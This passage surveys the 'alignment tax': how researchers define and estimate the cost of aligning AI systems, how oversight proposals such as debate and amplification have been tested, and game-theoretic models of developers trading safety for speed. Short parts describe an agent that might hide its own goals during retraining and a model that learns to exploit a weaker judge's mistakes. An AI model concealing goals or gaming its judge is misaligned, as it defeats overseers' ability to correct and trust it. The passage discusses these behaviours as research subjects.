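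Dai answered that a fast imitation of a human might have selfish goals, so it wouldn't obviously count as aligned. He suggested working out how to build iterated amplification with Opt and then seeing whether anyone could decide if the result was aligned. Nobody replied to this suggestion. His proposal seems a sound test of whether researchers can recognise an aligned system at all, which any competitive solution also requires. Christiano worries that a solution found without requiring competitiveness may teach them little about finding a competitive one. Both points can be true, and the uncompetitive version may deserve a few months' work even if it has no commercial use.

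### How much overhead still counts as progress

In a discussion that Shlegeris started, one participant called a 0% tax a pipe dream but still wanted researchers to minimise the tax and, above all, keep it from reaching 100%. He asked whether Shlegeris would really regard a 1% tax as a failure, or was worried that the techniques would stop working beyond a certain level of ability.

Vivek Hebbar uses the term "alignment tax" only when an aligned system needs between 1% and 100 times more computing power than an unaligned one, and several developers go on competing for a while. If it needs between two and 25 orders of magnitude more, or nobody knows how to build it with any realistic amount, he says that alignment isn't solved. Dai's proposal could take researchers from having no method to having one that needs an absurd amount of computing power. On Hebbar's terms alignment would still be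 unsolved, though researchers would have a working design whose computing needs they could study. Christiano's ideal lies at or below the low end of the range that Hebbar calls a tax.

A solution with a very small alignment tax may be more realistic than it sounds if alignment also makes systems more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. It reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. About 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. These are opinions about research, though, and a technique can have a large tax even if its developers also want a more capable system. Only measurements of particular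 techniques can show whether the tax is small or negative.

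## Training cost, performance and timing as separate tests

Measuring an alignment tax first requires deciding which costs to count. Three researchers have each classified the possible costs, and their lists overlap but aren't identical.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated performance, cost and date. By his definitions, a system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as the best competing system, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive (or timeliness-competitive) if its developers can finish it sooner than the competition or not much later. He classified competitions the same way. In a date competition, for instance, being early helps a developer win. Most competitions mix all three kinds.

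Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, used only two tests in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He counted a proposal as training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could carry it out without using up the whole lead, and as performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divided the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. The performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with the unaligned baseline. The development tax consists of researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into a sufficiently aligned one.

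| What the developer gives up | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and work before release | Cost | Training | Development tax |
| Calendar time before release | Date | Training | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Money for each use | Cost | No clear place | Performance tax, after conversion into compute |
| Ability | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |

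Hubinger proposed most of this mapping in the comments on the forum copy of Kokotajlo's post, *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*. He mildly preferred his own division because researchers can use it to see what to fix. If the finished system isn't useful enough, they need a better training objective, and if it is too hard to produce, they need a better training process. Kokotajlo replied that cost and date vary independently. Some proposals are already well specified but need enormous compute, while others need little compute but a long period of tinkering.

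Kokotajlo also noticed that Hubinger's training test leaves out the cost of running a system. He expected that cost to matter much less for control of the future than the cost of creating the system. Another participant thought developers could bear a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, such as that of a technique that still needs human approval long after release. This is probably right for commercial products, because a company can spread a one-time cost over more customers but pays the running cost for every answer.

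Hubinger's performance test is also looser than Kokotajlo's, which compares a system with its rivals, and Leike's, which compares it with the unaligned baseline. Hubinger considers only whether the system can fill the roles people have in mind. A model that drafts every contract a law firm needs would pass, even if a rival's model makes fewer mistakes and the firm buys that one instead.

### Three futures that favour different strengths

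Kokotajlo split competitiveness because different kinds of it could decide who controls the future. He illustrated this with three scenarios, which he did not present as the most likely outcomes.

In a sudden takeoff, one project's AI reaches a level of ability at which it begins to improve very quickly and become much cheaper, until its owners have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Being early is then nearly all that matters, so a project that takes 100 days longer to build its system loses even if that system is twice as capable and half the price.

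In a gradual economic takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and nobody holds most of the power. The designs that offer the best combination of ability and price become the most popular, and so shape the future. A design that arrives a year late has plenty of time to catch up.

The final conflict takes place in a similar economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade fighting for control of the world through propaganda, alliances and intrigue. Clever strategy counts for more than wealth, so each faction wants the most capable AI advisers it can get and cares much less about their price.

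Kokotajlo then judged how three alignment techniques would fare in these scenarios, calling his verdicts "mere hot takes". Training the most advanced systems to have human values would take a long time to get right but would sacrifice little money or ability, so it suits the gradual takeover. Iterated amplification could be ready fairly early but would be more expensive and less capable. Those drawbacks matter little in a sudden takeoff, because a system only has to reach the level at which the takeoff begins and the leading project could easily attract investors. He thought the third technique, modifying AI systems to avoid having large effects on the world, was cheap, fairly quick and good enough for ordinary business, but hopeless in the final conflict, since an adviser to a world leader has to have an effect.

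Kokotajlo also applied the distinctions to the more general worry that aligned systems must eventually lose because some unaligned rival will cut ethical corners they won't. If cutting corners brings only small gains, they add up only over a long time and under very intense competition over cost and performance. They have less chance to add up in a race where timing matters. But a race decided only by timing also leaves no room for alignment work, so he suggested hoping for something in between.

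Kokotajlo later doubted part of his definition of date-competitiveness. If there are only a few major projects and all of them are fairly responsible, the design that could be ready first may not be built first, because its developers may wait for a safer one. How much a project loses by delaying then depends on its rivals' caution as well as their speed.

### Whether cost and performance are one quantity

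In the discussion of *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, a participant who was evidently Christiano (the others call him Paul) argued that developers can usually trade performance for cost continuously. He therefore treats the two as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead". He thought even nuclear weapons fit this measure, because one can work out how much more it would cost to do the same damage with conventional explosives.

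He admitted that the comparison is difficult across large gaps, since it is hard to imagine how anyone could sensibly spend a thousand times more on an old technology. He would instead compare each technology with the next one, which is 10% better, and count the steps, about seventy for a thousandfold difference.

Kokotajlo answered that the value of ability relative to price depends on the scenario. He supposed that being twice as intelligent might be worth as much to a system as costing a quarter of the price in the gradual takeover, or one percent of the price in the final conflict. Suppose an aligned system costs the same as its rival but is half as intelligent. On Kokotajlo's figures, it is as badly placed as an equally intelligent system at four times the price in the gradual takeover (an overhead of 300%) and at a hundred times the price in the final conflict (9,900%). Because the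 overhead differs between scenarios for the same two systems, Kokotajlo preferred to state the extra compute and the difference in ability separately.

The single measure works well when the loss of ability is small and people already pay for slightly better models, because market prices then show how much money the lost ability is worth. Alignment researchers worry most about large losses and systems that nobody has sold yet, and the measure works badly for both.

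Other participants suggested different mergers. One expected to discuss performance and date together, because the performance of most techniques would depend on how much research had gone into them. He remarked that, since Hubinger had merged cost and date, they now had every combination covered.

### Converting lost ability into inference compute

Leike turned the idea of a single measure into a procedure. Suppose an unaligned model scores *Z* on some ability and the aligned version scores less. If the aligned model needs *T*% more inference compute to reach *Z*, the tax on that ability is *T*%. In Leike's first example, a model has to try every task twice and keep the better answer, so the tax is 100%, the same as in the earlier case of the checking program.

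Leike's other example was a model that needs four tries on 10% of its tasks, which is a tax of 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one try and ten need four, which makes 130 tries instead of 100. Leike multiplied four by 10% and gave the tax as 40%, and a reader pointed out the mistake. He had counted all four tries on the harder tasks as extra, although the unaligned model would also have needed one. In general, a model that needs *n* tries on a fraction *f* of its tasks has a tax of *f* × (*n* − 1).

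The procedure works only if extra tries help. Suppose an unaligned model solves 80% of a set of problems and the aligned version solves 60%. If the aligned model's tries are independent and a perfect checker finds the correct answer whenever there is one, two tries solve 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the problems, so doubling the compute (a tax of 100%) more than makes up for the loss. But if alignment has removed an ability entirely, or the model refuses every request of a certain kind, fifty tries are no better than one and no finite tax is enough. Real checkers also make mistakes and use compute.

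Each figure applies to one ability. A model might have a 30% tax on translation and a negative tax on following instructions, as some models do. A single figure for the whole model depends on how much weight each ability gets, and a translation agency would weight them differently from a software company.

### What aligning InstructGPT cost

Leike also estimated the other two taxes for InstructGPT, the 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's demonstrations and judgements of answers. His "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He included the cost of writing the training software, hiring and managing the people who judged answers, computing power and the researchers' own work.

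Leike thought most of this cost did not depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. If so, a technique that cost 10% of GPT-3's budget would cost about 1% of a budget ten times as large, which is the falling share that Christiano's test requires. But Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning larger models, because a larger investment justifies a larger team. This makes the test hard for outsiders to apply. If a company spends 10% of each model's budget on alignment, it may need to spend that much, or it may be choosing to do a better job because it can afford to, and its accounts would look the same in both cases.

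Aligning GPT-3 took nine months, partly because the steps had to be done in order. The team had to collect prompts and demonstrations, train the model on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict people's preferences, use the second model to train the first, and have people evaluate the result. Most of these steps also needed some repetition and debugging. Hiring more people shortens some steps, but each has to wait for the one before. This is a reason to test timing separately from cost, since spending more money doesn't always make up for a delay.

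The figures are one insider's estimates of work at his own company, and the 5–20% range is wide. They also exclude earlier alignment research elsewhere in the field. Leike thought a solution that worked for all later systems would be a one-time development cost of advanced AI, and that nobody should count it as a cost of today's models, which don't need it.

### Scoring proposals that nobody had built

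Hubinger applied his two tests, along with two tests of safety, to eleven proposals for building advanced AI with machine learning. He described his own version of each proposal, which its inventors might not endorse. Four of the proposals show how the scoring worked.

In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate those assisted answers, and the person then works with the improved model. Hubinger thought this training could be competitive for intellectual work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, and only if the resulting models were transparent enough to pass safety checks. The finished system would perform well enough if people could always break hard tasks into easier ones, but not if some tasks needed flashes of insight that no group of people working this way could reproduce.

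In debate, a model learns to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. Self-play had worked for Go and StarCraft, but relying on a human judge limits how much data developers can collect, so Hubinger thought models trained by debate would have to learn much more from each example. He thought debate's performance had strong theoretical support. If each debater can question earlier versions of the other, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. He noted that no real debater is arbitrarily strong.

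Microscope AI is a model that only makes predictions. Researchers examine its insides to find out what it has learned, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. Hubinger thought developers could train powerful predictors competitively, but he didn't know how expensive it would be to extract the knowledge. Performance was the bigger question, since such a system can't act. It might be enough for a chief executive's few important decisions, but not for millions of small decisions that would cost too much to have people make.

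STEM AI learns only science, engineering and mathematics, so that it has no detailed model of people and is less able to deceive them. Its training competitiveness depends on whether hard scientific problems are much more difficult for machine learning than language is. Hubinger considered its narrowness one of the main obstacles to performance competitiveness, though a cure for a major disease could be worth more than anything a general system produces. He also thought that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, could not help to align the next AI.

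These verdicts are almost all conditional. Hubinger had nothing to measure, so he could not have said whether debate would make training 10% or ten times more expensive. Such assessments can still rule out some uses. For example, it is clear without building microscope AI that it won't control a robot's hand. Assessments can also identify an assumption that a proposal depends on, such as that people can always divide up hard tasks, which researchers can then test.

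Two assessors can easily judge different versions of the same approach. When Kokotajlo rated amplification as expensive, a participant in the discussion replied that it aimed for an overhead of around 10%. This seemed possible to the participant if checking the system's behaviour took little compute compared with training it. The participant also thought the best existing implementation would be neither competitive nor reliably aligned at larger scale. Kokotajlo had rated amplification as he understood it in 2020, while the participant was describing what it was meant to become.

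### Kokotajlo's dilemma

Shortly before he published his three kinds of competitiveness, Kokotajlo argued in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* that all "prosaic" proposals, meaning those based on current machine learning, face the same choice. He conjectured that the best AI will come from training the best algorithms towards the best objectives on the best data, and that developers who do without any one of these will be much less competitive.

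Suppose the best way to produce general intelligence is to train agents on a large collection of video games, and a developer wants a system that debates honestly. The developer can use the best algorithm to train a system from scratch on debates, but without training on the games, it will be much worse at finding the truth. Or the developer can train an agent on the games and then retrain it to debate. Kokotajlo feared that such an agent would already have its own goals and might hide them during the retraining. To stay competitive, developers would then have to create a misaligned system on purpose and try to fix it.

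One participant replied that language alone might be a rich enough source of training data. If so, debate and amplification would lose little by using only text, especially if the first advanced system is mainly meant to help build the next. Another participant doubted that predicting text would be enough, but saw no need to train in two stages. Developers could train an agent and a question-answerer together, so that the answerer always knows what the agent knows. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would have played nearly as well if it had learned to answer questions at the same time. The second participant thought it probably would have, but called this an empirical question.

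Kokotajlo then softened his claim, saying the dilemma would not arise if the most advanced AI turned out to be a text predictor with no goals. He also appears to have written a later comment accepting that models trained only to predict text have mostly been fine in practice and that he had doubted this too much. Developers did choose the second option in his dilemma, since InstructGPT was a retrained text predictor. But they now also train such models extensively by trial and error for high scores, which is closer to the video-game agent he worried about, and the concession doesn't cover that stage.

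### How the proposals had fared by 2026

Researchers have tested debate much more than the other three proposals. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In ordinary training of this kind, the stronger model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding.

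Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic. Training against the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for most real tasks, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having the answers. Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell without a critic. Developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so debate's advantage is greater than the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

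This is a small gain on Hubinger's performance test, at least in mathematics and over training with an unaided judge. The result is less favourable on his training test. Debate took longer to reach its peak because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only half of each batch to train the model to write solutions. The critic also needed a 150-word limit. Without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. The limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain itself. The model doesn't have to debate when it answers users, so most of the alignment tax should fall on training.

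Using a model as judge removes the shortage of human judges that worried Hubinger, but debate may help model judges less reliably than it helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people correct their own mistakes, but its effects on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found similarly mixed results on programming problems and logic puzzles. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges. In three of five pairings, debate made the judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a combined score, and in the other two it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the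 critic's claims instead of summarising them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single criticism, without further rounds, produced most of the benefit with less inference compute. This shorter format reduces the alignment tax, though only for judging finished answers, since they did not test its value in training.

The theory behind debate's high rating for performance has needed repairs. One weakness is that a dishonest debater may make an argument too complicated for the judge to assess. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), newer debate rules make progress on this problem, but their guarantees hold only on average and rest on weaker assumptions about what counts as a stable outcome between the debaters.

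Amplification has much less evidence behind it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists it among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test of amplification's main assumption, that people can divide up hard tasks. Handing out subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Hubinger had identified this assumption as the one on which amplification's performance depended, and the task where it failed is particularly important for safety.

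*Glyph* (2026) describes a medical research system similar to microscope AI. Researchers extract concepts from a model trained on clinical data and look for links between those concepts and later disease. Of the concepts they examined from radiology reports, 88.6% passed their test of whether a description captured the concept. At two outside sites, 76.6% and 86.7% of the descriptions remained valid. The researchers had expected a high rate because radiology reports already describe clinical findings in words. These results are encouraging on Hubinger's question about extracting knowledge, at least where the data are text, but they don't show that knowledge alone can replace AI agents.

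Developers have had less reason to build STEM AI because general models have become good at technical work. For example, Kenton and colleagues' mathematics solver was a version of Google's general-purpose Gemini, which has learned a great deal about people from their writing. A developer who trained only on science would lose the broad abilities customers pay for, and would need an advantage in science to compensate.

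Frontier companies don't appear to rely on debate or amplification in their products. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier company using such oversight protocols in production. The companies may have judged the protocols too expensive, may consider them unfinished, or may use them without saying so.

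## Mathematical models of developers who trade safety for speed

Researchers have mathematically modelled the incentives behind the argument that competing developers will abandon alignment techniques that put them at a disadvantage. In most of these models, each developer chooses how much to give up for safety while its rivals face the same choice. The modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, not what AI companies do. Models can still test the argument, because in some of them developers voluntarily accept a substantial alignment tax.

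### A race in which safety lowers the score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and it chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

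A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The alignment tax here is one point of score for each point of safety, and μ determines how much this affects which team wins. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, and full safety rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

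Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

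If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team can overtake a leader with safety *s* by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety to Δ/*e*.

| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Chance of disaster, smaller μ | Chance of disaster, larger μ |
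|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
| Own capability *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if μ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

For μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
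|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the danger in this model. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

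The effect of μ supports Christiano's requirement. The risk is lower when safety reduces a team's score less relative to the differences between teams, and teams take almost no precautions as μ approaches zero. But teams also accept a positive alignment tax in equilibrium. With two teams, full enmity, μ = 1 and no information, each gives up half a point of score, because a team that abandoned safety would cause a disaster if it won. With public information and *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6. This reduces its score by twice its lead, but the rival still prefers losing to taking the risk needed to win.

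### When better systems are harder to make safe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, reaching a given level of safety requires the same sacrifice for strong and weak systems. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let that sacrifice vary with performance. Developers in this model buy computing power and divide it between performance (*K*) and safety (*L*). Performance is *p* = *BK*ᵝ, and safety is *s* = *AL*ᵅ*p*⁻ᶿ. Safety is measured as the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

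The parameter θ represents the safety tax. When θ is positive, maintaining the same level of safety becomes more expensive as performance improves. The tax can also be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe.

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If developers multiply their spending on both safety and performance by *c*, the odds of safety change by a factor of *c*ᵅ⁻ᶿᵝ. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, four times as much computing power halves the odds of safety, for example from 75% to 60%. In this case, making computing power more expensive slows performance more than it harms safety.

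The threshold α/β is also where alignment begins to fail Christiano's sublinear test. To keep *s* constant as *K* grows, a developer has to increase *L* in proportion to *K* raised to the power θβ/α, which is slower than *K* itself only if θ is below α/β. If α = β and spending on performance grows a hundredfold, spending on safety must grow tenfold for θ = 0.5, a hundredfold for θ = 1, and ten-thousandfold for θ = 2. In this model, the test matters even if no developer abandons the technique, because cheap computing power makes the race safer if alignment passes the test and more dangerous if it fails.

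Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer can then both win and be safe. This assumes that only winning matters, so a developer gains nothing from building better AI sooner. Smaller subsidies can make things worse. The researchers checked their claims by computing equilibria for many sets of parameter values but did not prove them.

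### When the faster developer takes everything

*To regulate or not* (2019), the first in a series of papers by Han and colleagues, uses evolutionary game theory to model developers who copy strategies that have worked well for others. Safe developers bear an extra cost and work at speed 1. Unsafe ones work at speed *v* > 1, but with probability *r* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

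*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that safe development is better for the group and spreads when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), while unsafe development is better for the group and spreads when *r* is below 1 − 1/*v*. Between these thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. If ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed (*v* = 2), this happens at risks from 50% to 83%.

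The thresholds follow from four payoffs if the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way. Two safe developers get half a prize each, and a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets nothing. Because unsafe developers finish sooner, their winnings per unit of time are (1 − *r*)*v* against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Safety spreads when the two safe payoffs add up to more than the two unsafe ones, which means ½ > 1.5(1 − *r*)*v*.

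These formulas imply that even if the tax is only 1%, meaning unsafe developers are 1% faster, a race to the bottom occurs when the risk is between about 1% and 67%. Reducing the tax from 100% to 1% therefore doesn't stop unsafe development from spreading when the risk is 60%. This result supports the strictest version of the requirement, in which the tax has to be zero, but it assumes that a developer who is 1% faster takes the whole prize. In a later version of the model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers may discover that a developer ignored safety and refuse its products, which gives safe developers some protection.

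### A leader four months ahead

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice between safety and speed depends on the prize and on the rival's response. A company is four months ahead of its only rival. A technique would reduce the chance that its AI causes a disaster from 30% to 10%. The developer who finishes first wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The company values its own success at 100, a disaster at 0, and the rival's success at 100 minus what it loses by being overtaken.

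Without the technique, the company wins and expects 70% of 100, or 70. If the technique takes three months, the company still finishes a month ahead and expects 90. It therefore uses the technique, however much it would hate to be overtaken and whatever the rival does, because a one-month lead is worth as much to it as a four-month lead.

If the technique takes six months and the rival doesn't use it, the rival wins by two months. When the cost of being overtaken is 50, the company then expects 70% of 50, or 35, from using it, so it skips the technique. If the rival reciprocates by using the technique too, the company stays four months ahead and expects 90. The table shows what the company expects from using the six-month technique. The company uses it if that figure is above 70.

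| Cost of being overtaken | Rival never reciprocates | 50% chance that it does | 80% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 | 73 | 83 |
| 50 | 35 | 63 | 79 |
| 100 | 0 | 45 | 72 |

The rival's willingness to reciprocate also depends on how much it would lose by being overtaken. If it reciprocates, it finishes second and expects 90% of (100 minus that loss). If it skips the technique, it wins and expects 70. With a loss of 20, reciprocating is worth 72, so a rival that sees the company use the technique will follow. With a loss of 50, reciprocating is worth only 45, so the rival will skip the technique unless it has some other reason to use it, such as a law or a threat. Without such outside pressure, both developers will accept a six-month tax only if their rivalry is mild.

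The result also depends on the rule that the first to finish wins everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead uses a contest in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 1.08. A company four months ahead of one rival then wins 57% of the time, and one two months behind wins 46% of the time. With these odds in the example and a loss of 50 from being overtaken, the company expects a payoff of 60 if it uses the six-month technique and 55 if it skips it, so it uses the technique even if the rival never does. If the loss is 100, using it is still slightly better (42 against 40).

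*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, makes a similar assumption about how much speed matters. In its model, a country that races reduces its safety from 1 to 0.85. If the technology is predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1), racing raises a country's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 82%. If the uncertainty is 1, racing raises that chance only to 54%.

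In Gan's general formula for two or more labs, each of *N* racing labs accepts another month of delay if it reduces the cumulative danger by at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the contest rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's figures of *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that bound every lab, it would be 0.25%. A racing lab will therefore still delay for safety, but only if each month reduces the danger by about 33 times as much as the rule would require.

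### Rivals who can answer back

In the example, each company makes one decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *b*.

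The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing is. Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. Above (1 − *g*)*a*, the reverse is true. Between these two values, both are equilibria. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this range is 0.5 to 1.

In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. It therefore slows only if it expects the rival to slow too. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader gives up its whole lead by letting its rival catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. Most plans for using a lead assume the leader will give up less. In the middle range, the threat of permanent racing is enough to keep both firms cooperating.

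Such threats work only if firms can see each other's progress. If a firm's models stay hidden for *L* months, it can gain a secret lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.5, the lead equals three months of racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. Knowledge about rivals usually hurts in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it helps here because firms can respond to what they learn, which makes cheating less profitable.

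*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. They do so in every equilibrium if they have too little trust in each other's rationality. Leaders may also be able to bargain for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

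Gan's model also shows that one lab can reduce the risk without any agreement. Three racing labs each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts that share to almost zero, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three cut their share to almost zero, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction. This is evidence against the claim that a measure that slows a lab down is worthless unless every lab adopts it, although the remaining risk is very high.

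### When safer technology encourages more risk

Lowering the alignment tax doesn't always make a race as safe as expected. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy either the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build or a weaker version they understand better. In one low-enmity case, both states always use the riskiest version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, a state that is behind waits until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader also waits. Reducing that chance from 21% to 16% can therefore increase the overall danger, because both states start taking a risk they had avoided. Further safety improvements reduce the danger again.

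Gan found a weaker form of this effect. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change their behaviour, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter of the gain, so the risk falls only to 66%. A competitive technique would still help in Gan's model, but by less than one would expect from testing the technique alone.

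*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

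### What the numbers rest on

Gan's figures are scenario inputs, though they look more realistic than those of the older models. The 75% risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't be evidence that labs do this. When Gan started from a risk of 25% instead, the threshold for accepting a month's delay fell from 8.3% to 1.7%.

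Several recent models also leave out the choice of which safety techniques to develop, which the competitiveness requirement is meant to guide. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety research advances at a fixed speed. Developers can increase safety only by waiting, so nobody can invent a technique that achieves the same safety with less delay. The results are relevant to whether a developer will accept delay, but much less relevant to which techniques researchers should look for.

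Researchers have also had people play races of this kind. In the two-player game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does, but raises the player's risk of losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind turned to unsafe development, much as some laggards do in Stafford and colleagues' model. *Humans Are More Diverse* also finds that advanced language models follow more extreme policies than people do in the same game, which is a reason for caution about using AI systems as stand-ins for human decision-makers. The human players are themselves imperfect stand-ins for AI developers, because they had no customers, investors or safety staff to answer to.

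## Experiments on what alignment training does to a model's abilities

Models of a race between developers assume a size for the alignment tax. Researchers can measure part of the actual tax by testing a model before and after aligning it. Most of these experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so they mainly measure lost ability. Results range from small gains to losses of almost 40 points out of 100.

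### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

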